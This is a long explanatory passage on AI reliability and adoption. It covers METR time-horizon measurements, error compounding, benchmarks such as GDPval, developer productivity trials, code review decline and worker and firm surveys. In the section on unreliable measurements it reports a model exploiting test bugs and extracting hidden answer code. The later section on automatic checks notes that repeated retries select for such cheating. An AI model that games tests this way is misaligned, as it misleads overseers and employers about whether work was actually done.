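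All this assumes that errors are easy to find. A reviewer may not be able to spot a wrong assumption in a financial model without rebuilding the model. If a check costs $60 and catches only 60% of failures, the AI has to succeed 94% of the time before the firm gains anything. It would take trials inside firms to learn whether real reviewers catch closer to 90% or 60% of failures.

### How errors compound

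Work that takes a day usually has many steps, and one bad step can ruin the result. If every step must succeed and the errors are independent, the success rate for the whole task is the rate for one step multiplied by itself once per step. Over 20 steps,

0.99^20 ≈ 82%

0.95^20 ≈ 36%

AI that seems excellent at each step can therefore be far below the reliability threshold for the whole task. To finish a 20-step task 97% of the time, it would need to get each step right about 99.85% of the time.

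An agent that corrects its own mistakes avoids much of this, so on long tasks recovering from errors can matter as much as avoiding them. If the agent got 95% of steps right at first but repaired nine in ten of its errors, it would finish the 20 steps 90% of the time.

### METR's time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures how their success rate falls as tasks get longer. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks for *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One task, picking out a certain type of file from four file names, takes a person three seconds. Another, making a program for testing financial trades run 30 times faster, takes about eight hours.

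Skilled professionals attempted most of the tasks against the clock, and METR averaged the times of those who succeeded. AI agents then attempted each task about eight times. For each agent, Kwa and colleagues fitted the curve

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/T)^β)

where *t* is the time a person needs, *T* is the length at which the agent succeeds half the time, and β sets how steeply success falls around that point. *T* is the agent's 50% time horizon, and the 80% horizon comes from the same curve.

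The best 50% horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in 2025, doubling about every seven months. The 80% horizons grew at nearly the same rate but were four to six times shorter.

Kwa and colleagues also read samples of failed attempts and found that agents had become better at recovering from mistakes. In 12 of 31 failed attempts, a version of GPT-4 kept repeating an action that had already failed. The later model o1 did so in only 2 of 32, but it abandoned the task too early in half of its failures.

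METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a web page that tracks new models, added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, with a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. These horizons measure how long the tasks take people. Agents usually finish several times faster, so the 16-hour figure does not mean that the model can work unattended for 16 hours. It also does not mean that the model can replace an experienced employee for two days, because METR compares its human testers to new hires or freelancers who do not know the project.

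When Kwa and colleagues tested a small set of real jobs from METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who normally maintained it. The AI agents' success rates matched those predicted from the contractors' times. If the same ratio applied elsewhere, a task that takes an outsider 16 hours would take an insider one to three.

However, humans fell far short of 98% in these tests. In the two suites with longer tasks, only 286 of 558 human attempts (51%) succeeded. METR thinks many failed for reasons unrelated to ability, so an employee might do much better. Still, an employer who demands near-perfect AI may be holding it to a standard that current staff don't meet.

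### Why the longest measurements are unreliable

METR warned in May that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, mainly because it had run out of hard tasks. METR (2026) had expanded its suite to 228 tasks in January, but only 31 of them took people eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for five of those and estimated the rest. When METR (2026) reviewed its statistics in March, it found that about 80% of such estimates were within a factor of four of the true length. The tasks with the longest estimated times are the most likely to be overestimated, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models.

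METR's suite has so few long tasks that a handful of them can change the result. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours on the full suite but only 7 hours 11 minutes on the tasks METR had kept private.

The choice of curve also affects the estimates. METR's curve implies that a strong model should almost never fail a very short task, but models occasionally do. When METR recalculated Opus 4.6's results as if it had solved every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, despite the better record. The new curve was steeper, which also nearly doubled the 80% horizon, to more than two hours.

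Cheating made the problem worse. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model exploited bugs in the tests and in one case extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Its 50% horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it discarded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these numbers robust. An employer would probably prefer the 11.3-hour figure, because work that only appears to pass a check is one of the most expensive kinds of failure.

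In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) estimated how difficult METR's tasks were for AI. They found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes were hardly more difficult than tasks that take 2 minutes. Extending a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. They do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. The trend is also more reliable than any single estimate, because an unusually easy set of tasks raises every model's score.

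METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of tasks AI can finish now doubles every 3.6 months.

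### From 50% to 99%

Many employers need success rates that METR cannot measure. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple way to estimate them in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). He assumed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute that a task would take a human. Under this assumption, the agent has a half-life. If its half-life is one hour, it succeeds half the time on a one-hour task and a quarter of the time on a two-hour task, because it has to get through the first hour and then the second.

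The horizon at any success rate *p* follows from the 50% horizon:

horizon at p = 50% horizon × ln(p)/ln(0.5)

This makes the 80% horizon about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. A 16-hour horizon at 50% becomes about 5 hours at 80% and 14 minutes at 99%. A horizon of a 40-hour week at 50% becomes about 35 minutes at 99%.

Claude Mythos Preview's measured 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes is well below the predicted 5 hours. The gap could be wider, since METR gave 16 hours as a minimum. The two measured figures are also not fully independent, because METR reads both from one fitted curve.

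Other AI models deviate in the same direction, and Ord revised his view in February 2026 in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. The researcher Gus Hamilton had fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution, in which the failure rate can rise or fall during a task. The best fit for every AI model had a falling rate. With a falling rate, agents do better than the half-life model predicts on tasks longer than their 50% horizon, but worse on shorter ones, which are the tasks an employer might hand over.

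If Claude Mythos Preview's 50% horizon is exactly 16 hours, a Weibull curve through its 50% and 80% horizons puts its 99% horizon at about 2 minutes. The type of curve METR uses puts it at about 4 minutes, and the half-life model puts it at 14. Ord notes that Weibull and METR-type curves fitted to the data can give estimates that differ by a factor of 20, and he calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain".

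The failure rate might also appear to fall only because some tasks are much harder for AI than others of the same length. Agents fail most of the hard ones early on, so the rate across all tasks falls with length even if it stays constant within each task. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) proved that METR's curves alone cannot distinguish these explanations, and tried to separate them using repeated attempts at the same task. No model clearly showed a failure rate that fell within tasks. For the five strongest models in METR's older data, the evidence pointed to a rising rate, as if mistakes accumulated. But this result depends on assumptions that the data cannot confirm, and it was no longer clear in the newer data when Zhao used only tasks with measured human times.

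### Tests that resemble paid work

A computer can score most of METR's tasks, but it can rarely score office work. For *GDPval*, a test from OpenAI, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) asked professionals with an average of 14 years' experience to create tasks from their own work. The tasks cover 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to American GDP. Other professionals then compared the AI's report, spreadsheet or design with a human expert's, without knowing which was which. In autumn 2025, the best model matched or beat the expert in just under half of the comparisons. In December, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 did so in about 71%.

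These percentages do not belong in the threshold formula because they are not success rates. AI can lose the comparison with work that a client would accept, or win it with a polished report that contains an expensive error. Patwardhan and colleagues also found that models did better with more context, which workers often have to find for themselves in a real job. Their cost analysis assumed human oversight, so it corresponds to checked AI, which they thought could be cheaper and faster than experts working alone.

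*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to measuring *p*. It tested agents on 240 complete projects that freelancers had done for pay, in fields such as architecture, animation and game design. Evaluators decided whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version in place of the freelancer's. The best agent passed on only 2.5% of projects.

That result is a year old, and models have improved a lot since, so it is a poor guide to what they can do now. The contrast with GDPval is still informative because researchers ran both tests at about the same time. Models that were close to experts at producing a single document almost always failed to deliver a whole project. Compounding errors would produce such a gap, but it may also reflect the video, drawings and three-dimensional models in freelance projects, which AI handled badly.

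AI still does worse on tasks where success is hard to define. For its November update, METR asked models to design new tests of AI and had its researchers judge the results. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the researchers found none of the tests useful.

Data from real work support the same conclusion. According to TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, by October 2026 OpenAI's agents completed, without human help, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. The technology writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such figures show how badly METR's chart overstates what AI can do in practice. He is right about the level of performance, because an AI with a 50% horizon of a week should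 succeed on far more than half of three-hour tasks. But OpenAI's figures had been 23% and 13% in March. AI's performance on real work may be years behind its performance on the benchmark and still improve about as quickly.

### Consistency, robustness and predictability

An average success rate hides much of what an employer needs to know. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues borrow standards from fields such as aviation and nuclear power and separate several properties:

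- Consistency is whether an agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task under identical conditions.
- Robustness is whether it copes when conditions change, for instance when someone words a request differently or a tool stops working.
- Predictability is whether it can recognize when it is likely to fail.

They also measure safety, or how much harm the failures do, which affects *L*. They tested 14 models on two benchmarks and found that large gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. The finding fits Kapoor and Narayanan's case for slow diffusion, but it could also be expected if developers compete mainly on average scores.

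In METR's tests on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its average success rate was about 50%, which is too low for work where errors are expensive. But if the agent could identify the tasks it always solves, a firm could give it those without checking the results and keep people on the others. This predictability could let firms begin replacing workers long before the average success rate reached the threshold for such work.

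Consistency can also make errors more expensive. A human bookkeeper who gets 2% of invoices wrong makes scattered mistakes. An AI system might misread one supplier's format and make the same mistake on 10,000 invoices before anyone noticed. If this damaged the firm's accounts or its relationship with the supplier, the loss could be much larger than from 10,000 separate errors.

### Retries, automatic checks and faster progress

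If software can check at almost no cost whether the AI has succeeded, as tests often can for computer code, the firm can let the AI try again after a failure. An AI that succeeds half the time, with each attempt independent, succeeds within three attempts 87.5% of the time. In the earlier example, this would cost at most $15.

However, attempts are not independent. With the pattern METR found for GPT-5, three attempts would raise success from 50% to only about 63%, and no number of attempts could raise it above 67%, because a third of the tasks fail every time. This pattern seems to be common. Zhao notes that Nguyen and Fithian found that repeated attempts at a task all had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if attempts were independent. Retrying with a different model might help more, since it might fail on different tasks.

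Automatic checks also have to measure the right thing. GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating shows that an agent can learn to pass a test without doing the work, and a firm that retried until the test passed would be selecting for that kind of cheating. Automatic checks work best where they cover nearly everything the customer cares about, so they suit a program that converts files between two formats much better than a marketing plan.

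Faster progress does more to weaken the case for a long delay. If today's best AI completes a task half the time and a firm needs 97%, then under the half-life model the 50% horizon has to double about 4.5 times before the AI reaches that level on the same task. That would take a little over two and a half years at the seven-month doubling time that Kwa and colleagues measured, or about 18 months if the horizon doubled every four months. Under the Weibull curve that fits Claude Mythos Preview, it would take about 6.5 doublings, or a little over two years at the faster rate.

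For the kind of work METR tests, a high reliability threshold therefore seems to delay replacement by a few years, rather than the decades that electrification took. This holds only if the trend continues and progress at a 50% success rate carries over to 97%. METR has found similar growth at 50% and 80%, but nobody has measured it at higher rates.

In a list of its method's limitations, METR (2026) reports that time horizons for using a computer by looking at its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software tasks. Reaching the software level would take another five to seven doublings, or around two years if these horizons also double every four months. METR also warns that doubling the time horizon does not double the amount of work AI can take over. An agent that needed half as many human interventions would probably fail in more complicated ways, so each intervention would take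 more work.

Reliability thresholds are thus a serious obstacle where errors do serious damage, are hard to find and are slow to appear. AI may already be reliable enough for work where mistakes do little damage or a computer can detect them. If so, employers who still don't use it for that work have some other reason.

### Why adoption could come late and then suddenly

A threshold can also make steady progress look like no progress. In the half-life model, once failures are rare, each doubling of the horizon roughly halves the failure rate on a given task. In the earlier example of a task on which an error costs $10,000, the person costs $300 on average, including the cost of the 2% of attempts that go wrong.

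| Months from the start | AI failure rate | Average cost of unchecked AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8% | $805 |
| 4 | 4% | $405 |
| 8 | 2% | $205 |
| 12 | 1% | $105 |

The failure rate halves every four months, but the firm's best choice changes only once. It has no reason to use unchecked AI until some point between the fourth and eighth months. By the end of the year, using it would save nearly two thirds of the cost of each task. Many firms could switch at the same time because they would be buying the same few models. The jumps that Gans and Goldfarb found for interdependent tasks would make adoption even more sudden.

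The jump would be softer because firms differ in what errors cost them and in how good their staff are, so they would switch to AI at different times. Many would also have adopted AI whose work is checked earlier on, which would spread the loss of human work over a longer period. The change would be most abrupt where nobody can check the work before it takes effect, as in a live telephone call or a driverless car, and where most employers face similar losses from errors.

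Employers also have to discover that the AI has crossed the threshold. About 100 successes in a row give 95% confidence that the true success rate is at least 97%. Reaching the same confidence for a 99% success rate takes about 300, and for 99.9% about 3,000. METR likewise estimates that it would need about 300 varied tasks at each length to measure a 99% horizon. Where mistakes take years to appear, as with mortgages, the developer would probably replace the model before the employer finished testing it.

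## Trials and field studies inside firms

The first trials of AI at work mostly timed people on short, self-contained tasks. *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023) measured how GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code as the user types, affected the time programmers took to build a simple web server. In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) gave 96 Google engineers a more complex task and found that AI cut the time by about 21%, with a wide margin of error. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) put the speedups in controlled coding trials at 21% to 56%. They also cite the Boston Consulting Group experiment, an early trial with management consultants, as evidence that performance drops on tasks beyond the "jagged frontier" of what a model can do.

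Productivity gains were smaller in studies closer to ordinary work. *AI and jobs* (2025), a review of the evidence by del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, reports gains of 20% to 60% in controlled trials and 15% to 30% in field experiments. Gains were generally lower still when researchers studied adoption they had not arranged. More than 70% of the experiments used simple, well-defined tasks.

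### METR's trials with experienced developers

METR, the nonprofit that measures time horizons, tested harder work in early 2025. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 16 developers who had an average of five years' experience with their software projects. The developers listed 246 tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. When they used it, they mostly chose the code editor Cursor Pro with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

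Tasks took the developers 19% longer when they could use AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. They had expected AI to shorten their work by 24%, and afterward they believed it had shortened it by 20%.

The METR study's result is a good reason to distrust people's own estimates of how much AI helps them, but it soon became a poor guide to AI's actual effect. One participant wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that newer models already needed much less guidance and that people would be wrong to cite the result three months later. This developer had also kept some important tasks out of the study to avoid having to do them without AI.

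That problem got worse when METR (2026) ran a second trial, beginning in August 2025, with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Tasks took 18% less time with AI among the ten developers who returned from the first trial, and 4% less among the 47 new ones. Both margins of error include zero. METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up by then, but considers the size of the effect unreliable for several reasons:

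- Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off others.
- Between 30% and 50% of participants held back tasks that they did not want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it.
- Some were less likely to finish a task if they could not use AI, and one finished none of those tasks.
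- Developers who used agents often did other work while they waited, so they found it difficult to say how long each task took.

Most of these problems probably hide some of AI's benefit. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) reanalyzed the trial, adjusting for the mix of tasks and developers with values that deliberately favored a large effect, and estimated a speedup of about 20%. But no adjustment can recover the results of tasks that developers did not submit.

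METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but median answers about how much more valuable their work had become ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. Speed can increase more than value because people use AI for tasks they would not have bothered to do before. For example, a researcher might quickly build an interactive dashboard that would once have taken days but isn't very important to the project.

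Even the lower self-reported gains may be too high. METR's own staff, who knew that earlier self-reports had exceeded measured gains, reported the smallest gains of any group.

### A company that set out to double its output

He and colleagues studied a mid-sized software company that gave its programmers AI tools with no spending limit. In June 2025, its chief technology officer told staff to double their productivity within a year, measured in merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a set of code changes that a developer submits for review, and it is merged when it is added to the shared code.

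He and colleagues studied 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026. They measured how much each developer's output changed after the developer started using AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use had stayed the same.

The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, so the company reached its target in the tenth month. AI probably caused only part of the increase. The study's main estimate is that AI raised a developer's output by 46% at the level of use reached by April. Averaged over all the months since adoption, the estimated gain ranges from about 14% to 42%, depending on the statistical method, and the lowest estimates are not clearly different from zero.

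The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, which suggests that developers did not meet the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain. The company's bill for Claude Code, its main AI tool, rose from $42 to $856 a month per developer between July 2025 and April 2026. That is about $19 per pull request, small compared with an engineer's pay.

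Checking the work was harder to scale up. The number of pull requests tripled, while the number of people reviewing them grew by half. The share that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share in which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated reviewers went from covering 19% of pull requests to 84%.

### From code to a finished product

A merged pull request can still be far from a product that customers use. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tracked work beyond the merge, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier, when fewer people would have been using AI undetected.

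The table shows how much each kind of AI tool increased output 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. A commit is a saved batch of changes, a repository usually holds one project, and a release is a version packaged for users.

| Output | Autocomplete | Agents working alongside the developer | Agents working alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% | 658% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% |
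| Pull requests opened | 11% | 65% | 72% |
| Repositories worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | not measured |

Demirer and colleagues add the columns to get their main result, which is that AI raised commits by about 180% and releases by 30%. The columns come from different groups of adopters, so no single group necessarily had the whole increase. The releases figure also leaves out agents working alone, because they cannot publish releases. However, the gains also shrink sharply from commits to releases within each of the first two columns, so this pattern does not depend on adding the columns.

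The figures are averages of each developer's percentage change, so someone who goes from one commit a week to two counts as much as someone who goes from 50 to 100. Agents working alongside developers increased commits by 217% among the least active quarter of developers and by 62% among the most active quarter. A firm that employs full-time programmers can probably expect an increase closer to 62%.

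Some of the increase may also be due to people adopting new tools when they are about to be busy. As a check, Demirer and colleagues found that commits rose by 23% among developers who adopted Docker, a popular non-AI tool.

Developers are releasing more new products, but total use of those products has not grown. Before agents became popular, developers released 30,000 to 50,000 new iPhone apps a month, and by April 2026 they released about 100,000. New Chrome extensions rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000. Yet the total ratings or downloads that each month's releases received in their first three months stayed flat or fell. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%.

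### Why the gains shrink

Part of the drop from lines of code to commits is a measurement problem, because AI tends to write longer code than necessary, but the later drops are harder to explain this way.

Human review explains some of them. At the company He and colleagues studied, pull requests written with AI took about 20% longer than others to get from the first human review to merging. But colleagues usually review code after someone opens a pull request, so their review cannot explain why commits on GitHub rose by 109% and pull requests by only 65%. Developers may have been checking and combining the AI's work themselves before they submitted it.

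Many projects also seem to avoid the bottleneck by reviewing less. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61% of 33,596 pull requests that AI agents submitted to popular open-source projects. According to *On Autopilot?* (2026), 79% of merged pull requests that people wrote with AI received no outside review or comment. Someone may have read the code without leaving a record, and AI may not be the reason reviews are missing. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that reviewers at 224 organizations were typically 8.1 percentage points less likely to check AI-assisted pull requests than others, but the gap disappeared after weighting by contributor.

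At He and colleagues' company, developers did not reverse a larger share of changes as human review declined. This is evidence against a sudden fall in quality, although the reversal rate would not reveal security flaws or code that is hard to maintain. Review therefore limits output only as much as managers require it, at least until the consequences of skipping it appear.

The evidence on coordination is mixed. He and colleagues cite some studies that found AI adds coordination work. But Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report that AI in software development shifted time from project management to coding, which makes coordination less likely to be the main cause.

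**Weak demand** better explains the app store results. People have limited time to spend on their phones, so doubling the number of apps would not double use even if the new ones were excellent. Demirer and colleagues cannot tell whether the new apps are poor or just hard to find. They also have no data on software that companies write for their own use or sell to other businesses, where demand might be stronger. The difference between speed and value in METR's survey also suggests weak demand. If developers use AI for projects that were not worth doing before, faster review will not make those projects valuable.

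Researchers disagree about whether the gains from AI grow because firms need **time to reorganize** or because models improve. In the company study, output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, and the gain grew to about 50% after three months and 99% after nine. He and colleagues compare this to computers, which raised productivity only after firms had changed how they worked. Demirer and colleagues instead credit better models. Among the earliest users of Claude Code, the gain fell and then leveled off for months before rising sharply when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5. The autocomplete model did not change during the study, and its early users had no such rise.

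He and colleagues could not separate the effects of experience and better models in their data. When they tested a made-up model release in August 2025, its effect appeared as large as those of the real releases. Every firm will have to go through its own months of adjustment if experience is the main cause, but most firms could gain at once from each new model if better models are.

Old code seems to be a more lasting obstacle. AI raised output by 44% in the company's repositories created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, and that smaller gain could be due to chance. Electric motors were similarly easier for factory owners to use well in new buildings. The newer code also used more modern technology, so its age may not be the only reason for the larger gain.

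### Frey's verification tax

The economist Carl Benedikt Frey expects the need to check AI's work to limit its effect on the whole economy. In *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution*, Frey (2026) argued that computers sped up calculation and access to information without creating much extra checking. A spreadsheet does not invent arithmetic, and a source found online is the same as the copy in a library. AI produces the work itself and can be wrong in ways that look plausible, so someone with the expertise that AI was supposed to replace has to check it. Frey calls this cost a "verification tax":

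net time saved = time saved producing a draft − time spent making sure it is right

He cites a field study in which an AI assistant made customer-support workers about 14% more productive. Their tasks were standardized and easy to check. He contrasts this with METR's first trial, in which AI made experienced developers slower. But METR had said that AI was probably speeding developers up ten weeks before he wrote this in May 2026. His contrast with computers also leaves out the other work that computers created, such as choosing formats and maintaining machines. David blamed this work for some of the disappointing early results from computers.

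Demirer and colleagues come closest to answering Frey, although they do not discuss him. They argue that the bottleneck moves as AI takes over later stages of the work. Autocomplete only helps people write code, but agents working alone also open pull requests, and they increased the number of pull requests by more than the number of commits. If later systems could also review, test and publish software reliably, much more of the gain would reach users.

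This is a good answer for software, where tests can catch many errors and a developer can often undo a bad change. It is less convincing when a particular person has to answer for the work. Frey describes an emergency court filing by the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell in which opposing lawyers found citations that AI had invented. He also notes that a federal judge in Texas requires lawyers to certify that they verified AI-drafted language by traditional legal research. Better AI would not reduce that work unless the court changed its rule.

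### Assistance inside an existing firm

Nearly all these studies measure people who keep their jobs and use AI as an aid. They are therefore weak evidence about a drop-in remote worker, which would not need a person to write its instructions and wait for its answers. Agents working alone are the closest comparison, and the increase in pull requests suggests that handing over a whole task can produce larger gains than getting help with part of it. But an opened pull request is only a proposed change, and He and colleagues cite research in which people accepted agents' pull requests less often than those written by humans.

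The studies also miss most of the gains from reorganizing a whole firm. When researchers compare developers or tasks within one company, both groups have the same managers, customers and deadlines. If a reorganization helped everyone equally, the difference between the groups would not change. The method in He et al. has this problem, although it does capture some changes that began when individual developers adopted AI. Many firms may have had little reorganization to measure, since Del Rio-Chanona et al. found that traditional companies often changed very little even when individual workers became more productive.

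Careful studies also go out of date quickly. Demirer and colleagues' adopters started using agents in 2025, and He and colleagues' data end in April 2026. METR expects randomized trials to become more expensive as AI improves, because participants will have to spend longer on the tasks they do without it. It is considering shorter, better-paid experiments, and trials that assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing. Even those would leave the rest of the firm unchanged. To measure the gains from reorganizing it, researchers would have to randomly assign whole teams or companies, and few employers are likely to agree.

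## Surveys, official statistics and usage records

Trials inside firms measure how much AI helps the people who use it. The effect on the whole economy also depends on how many people use it and for how much of their work. Surveys, payroll data and AI companies' usage logs give very different impressions of both.

### How fast use has spread

In 1984, three years after IBM released its PC, the US Census Bureau asked workers whether they used a computer for their job, and 25% did. In 2024, two years after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Bick, Blandin and Deming asked a national sample almost the same question about generative AI and found that 27% of workers used it (*The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, 2024).

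Bick and colleagues first concluded that AI was spreading at work about as fast as the PC had. In the 2026 journal version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, they raised their estimate of weekly users at work in late 2024 from 23% to 27% and concluded that AI was spreading faster than the PC had. When use at home was also counted, AI had spread faster than both the PC and the internet.

These comparisons count from each technology's first mass-market product. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, count from the first usable product. They date the PC from 1977, when the Apple II went on sale, and generative AI from February 2019, when OpenAI introduced its early language model GPT-2. For the internet, they use a single date, its commercial opening in 1995.

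| Technology | Share of workers using it | Years since first usable product | Years since mass-market product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI | 45% (2026) | 7 | 3.5 |
| PC | 46% (1993) | 16 | 12 |
| Internet | 42% (2001) | 6 | 6 |

Generative AI is well ahead of the PC on both clocks. It is ahead of the internet only if the clock starts with ChatGPT.

GPT-2 is an odd starting point, because METR's researchers put its time horizon at two seconds and it could do almost no office work. The ChatGPT date seems fairer. Esposito and Zhang start electricity's diffusion in 1896, with the power line from Niagara Falls to Buffalo, and note that motors supplied a tenth of factory power eight years later. Starting with Edison's first sales in 1882 would make that 22 years. A share of factory power is also closer to measuring intensity of use than the share of workers who use a chatbot at all.

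Most surveys show use still growing. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* reports that 62% of Americans in one survey series used generative AI at work or in private life by May 2026, but only a quarter of those users did so every day. Tom's Hardware's *Half of all US employees now use artificial intelligence at work* covers a February 2026 Gallup poll of 23,717 employees, in which half used AI at work and 28% used it daily or weekly. One other survey shows use at work falling, so the recent trend is less certain than the level of use.

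### What firms report

The Census Bureau also surveys businesses, but it changed its question about AI in November 2025. It had been asking whether firms used AI to produce goods or services, and the share of American firms with employees that did so rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to 10% in October 2025. When the Bureau began asking about AI in any business function, the share was immediately 17%, and it reached 24% by October 2026. Half of the increase from 10% to 24% appeared as soon as the wording changed, so comparing those two figures overstates how much adoption grew that year.

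Even the higher figure is far below other survey estimates. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares three estimates for the end of 2025: about 18% of firms had adopted AI, about 41% of workers used generative AI for their jobs, and 78% of the labor force worked at firms that had adopted AI.

All three can be true at once, because most firms are small and large ones adopt more often. If nine shops with five employees each don't use AI and one company with 955 employees does, then 10% of firms use AI, but they employ more than 95% of workers. Some of those workers may still not use it. Other workers use AI without telling anyone, and a business survey will miss them.

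*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. Of these firms, 69% used AI, most often to generate text. More than two thirds of the executives used it themselves in a typical week, for an average of 1.5 hours. Yet more than 90% of executives reported no effect on employment at their firm over the previous three years, and 89% reported none on sales per employee.

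The executives' own 1.5 hours of AI use is a poor measure of how much their firms use it, since chief executives and finance directors write little code and answer few customer questions. Their reports of no effect are more informative, because an executive might overlook a gain of half a percent but would probably notice one of 10%.

American executives surveyed for *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) were more positive. They reported productivity gains, although the measured gains were smaller than the ones they perceived. The gains seemed to come mainly from innovation and demand rather than from cutting costs. If firms were already widely using AI in place of staff, lower costs should have been more prominent.

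### How many hours of work involve AI

Bick, Blandin and Deming's quarterly survey provides the best measure of how intensively people use generative AI at work. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports that the share of employed adults who had used generative AI for work in the past week rose from 28.2% in the third quarter of 2024 to 39.2% in the second quarter of 2026. Over roughly the same period, the share of all work hours that involved AI rose from 4.1% to 6.3%.

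Weekly users therefore use AI for about 16% of their working time, if they work typical hours. That share has grown only slightly. The number of weekly users rose by 39% and the hours of AI use by 54%, so most of the increase in hours came from new users rather than heavier use.

The survey also asks users how much longer their week's work would have taken without AI. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026) reports that the time saved equaled 1.4% of all work hours in late 2024 and 2.2% in the spring of 2026. By these estimates, an hour spent with AI saves about 20 minutes.

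In their 2024 paper, Bick and colleagues calculated that time savings of 1.4% could raise productivity by 1.1%. At the same ratio, the recent rise in savings would add about 0.4 percentage points a year to productivity growth. Growth varies by more than that for other reasons, so a real gain could still be hard to find in national statistics.

Some of the reported time savings could also be imaginary, because these workers estimated them themselves. The developers in METR's study thought AI had made them faster when it had made them slower. Even real savings raise output only if people do something useful with the time.

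The variation in AI use across jobs gives some indication of what is holding it back. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) showed workers the ten most important tasks in their occupation and asked which they did and which they used AI for. In four out of five occupations, more than 20% of workers used AI, but the share exceeded 70% in only one occupation in six and did not exceed 70% for any single task.

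People who do the same task often differ in whether they use AI for it. If the models couldn't do the task, hardly anyone would use them for it. Bick and colleagues find signs that learning matters, since experienced users apply AI to more tasks and people who use it at work are more likely to use it at home. If so, people could use AI for more tasks as they gain experience, even if their employers don't reorganize anything.

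Rules and responsibilities also seem to matter. Clerical workers use AI less than its capabilities would predict, perhaps because of privacy and compliance requirements or because they have modest technical skills. Workers with more autonomy use it more than predicted.

### Earnings and hours in Denmark

Denmark has unusually good data on what happens to people after they start using AI. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024, covering 11 occupations that AI was likely to affect early, including accounting, software development and teaching. They linked the answers to government records of each person's pay, hours and occupation, then compared how these changed for chatbot users and similar non-users.

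"Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects" found that chatbots had no effect on earnings or recorded hours, and ruled out an average effect larger than 2% two years after ChatGPT's release. It also found no effect among people who used chatbots every day or among those who said they had become much more productive.

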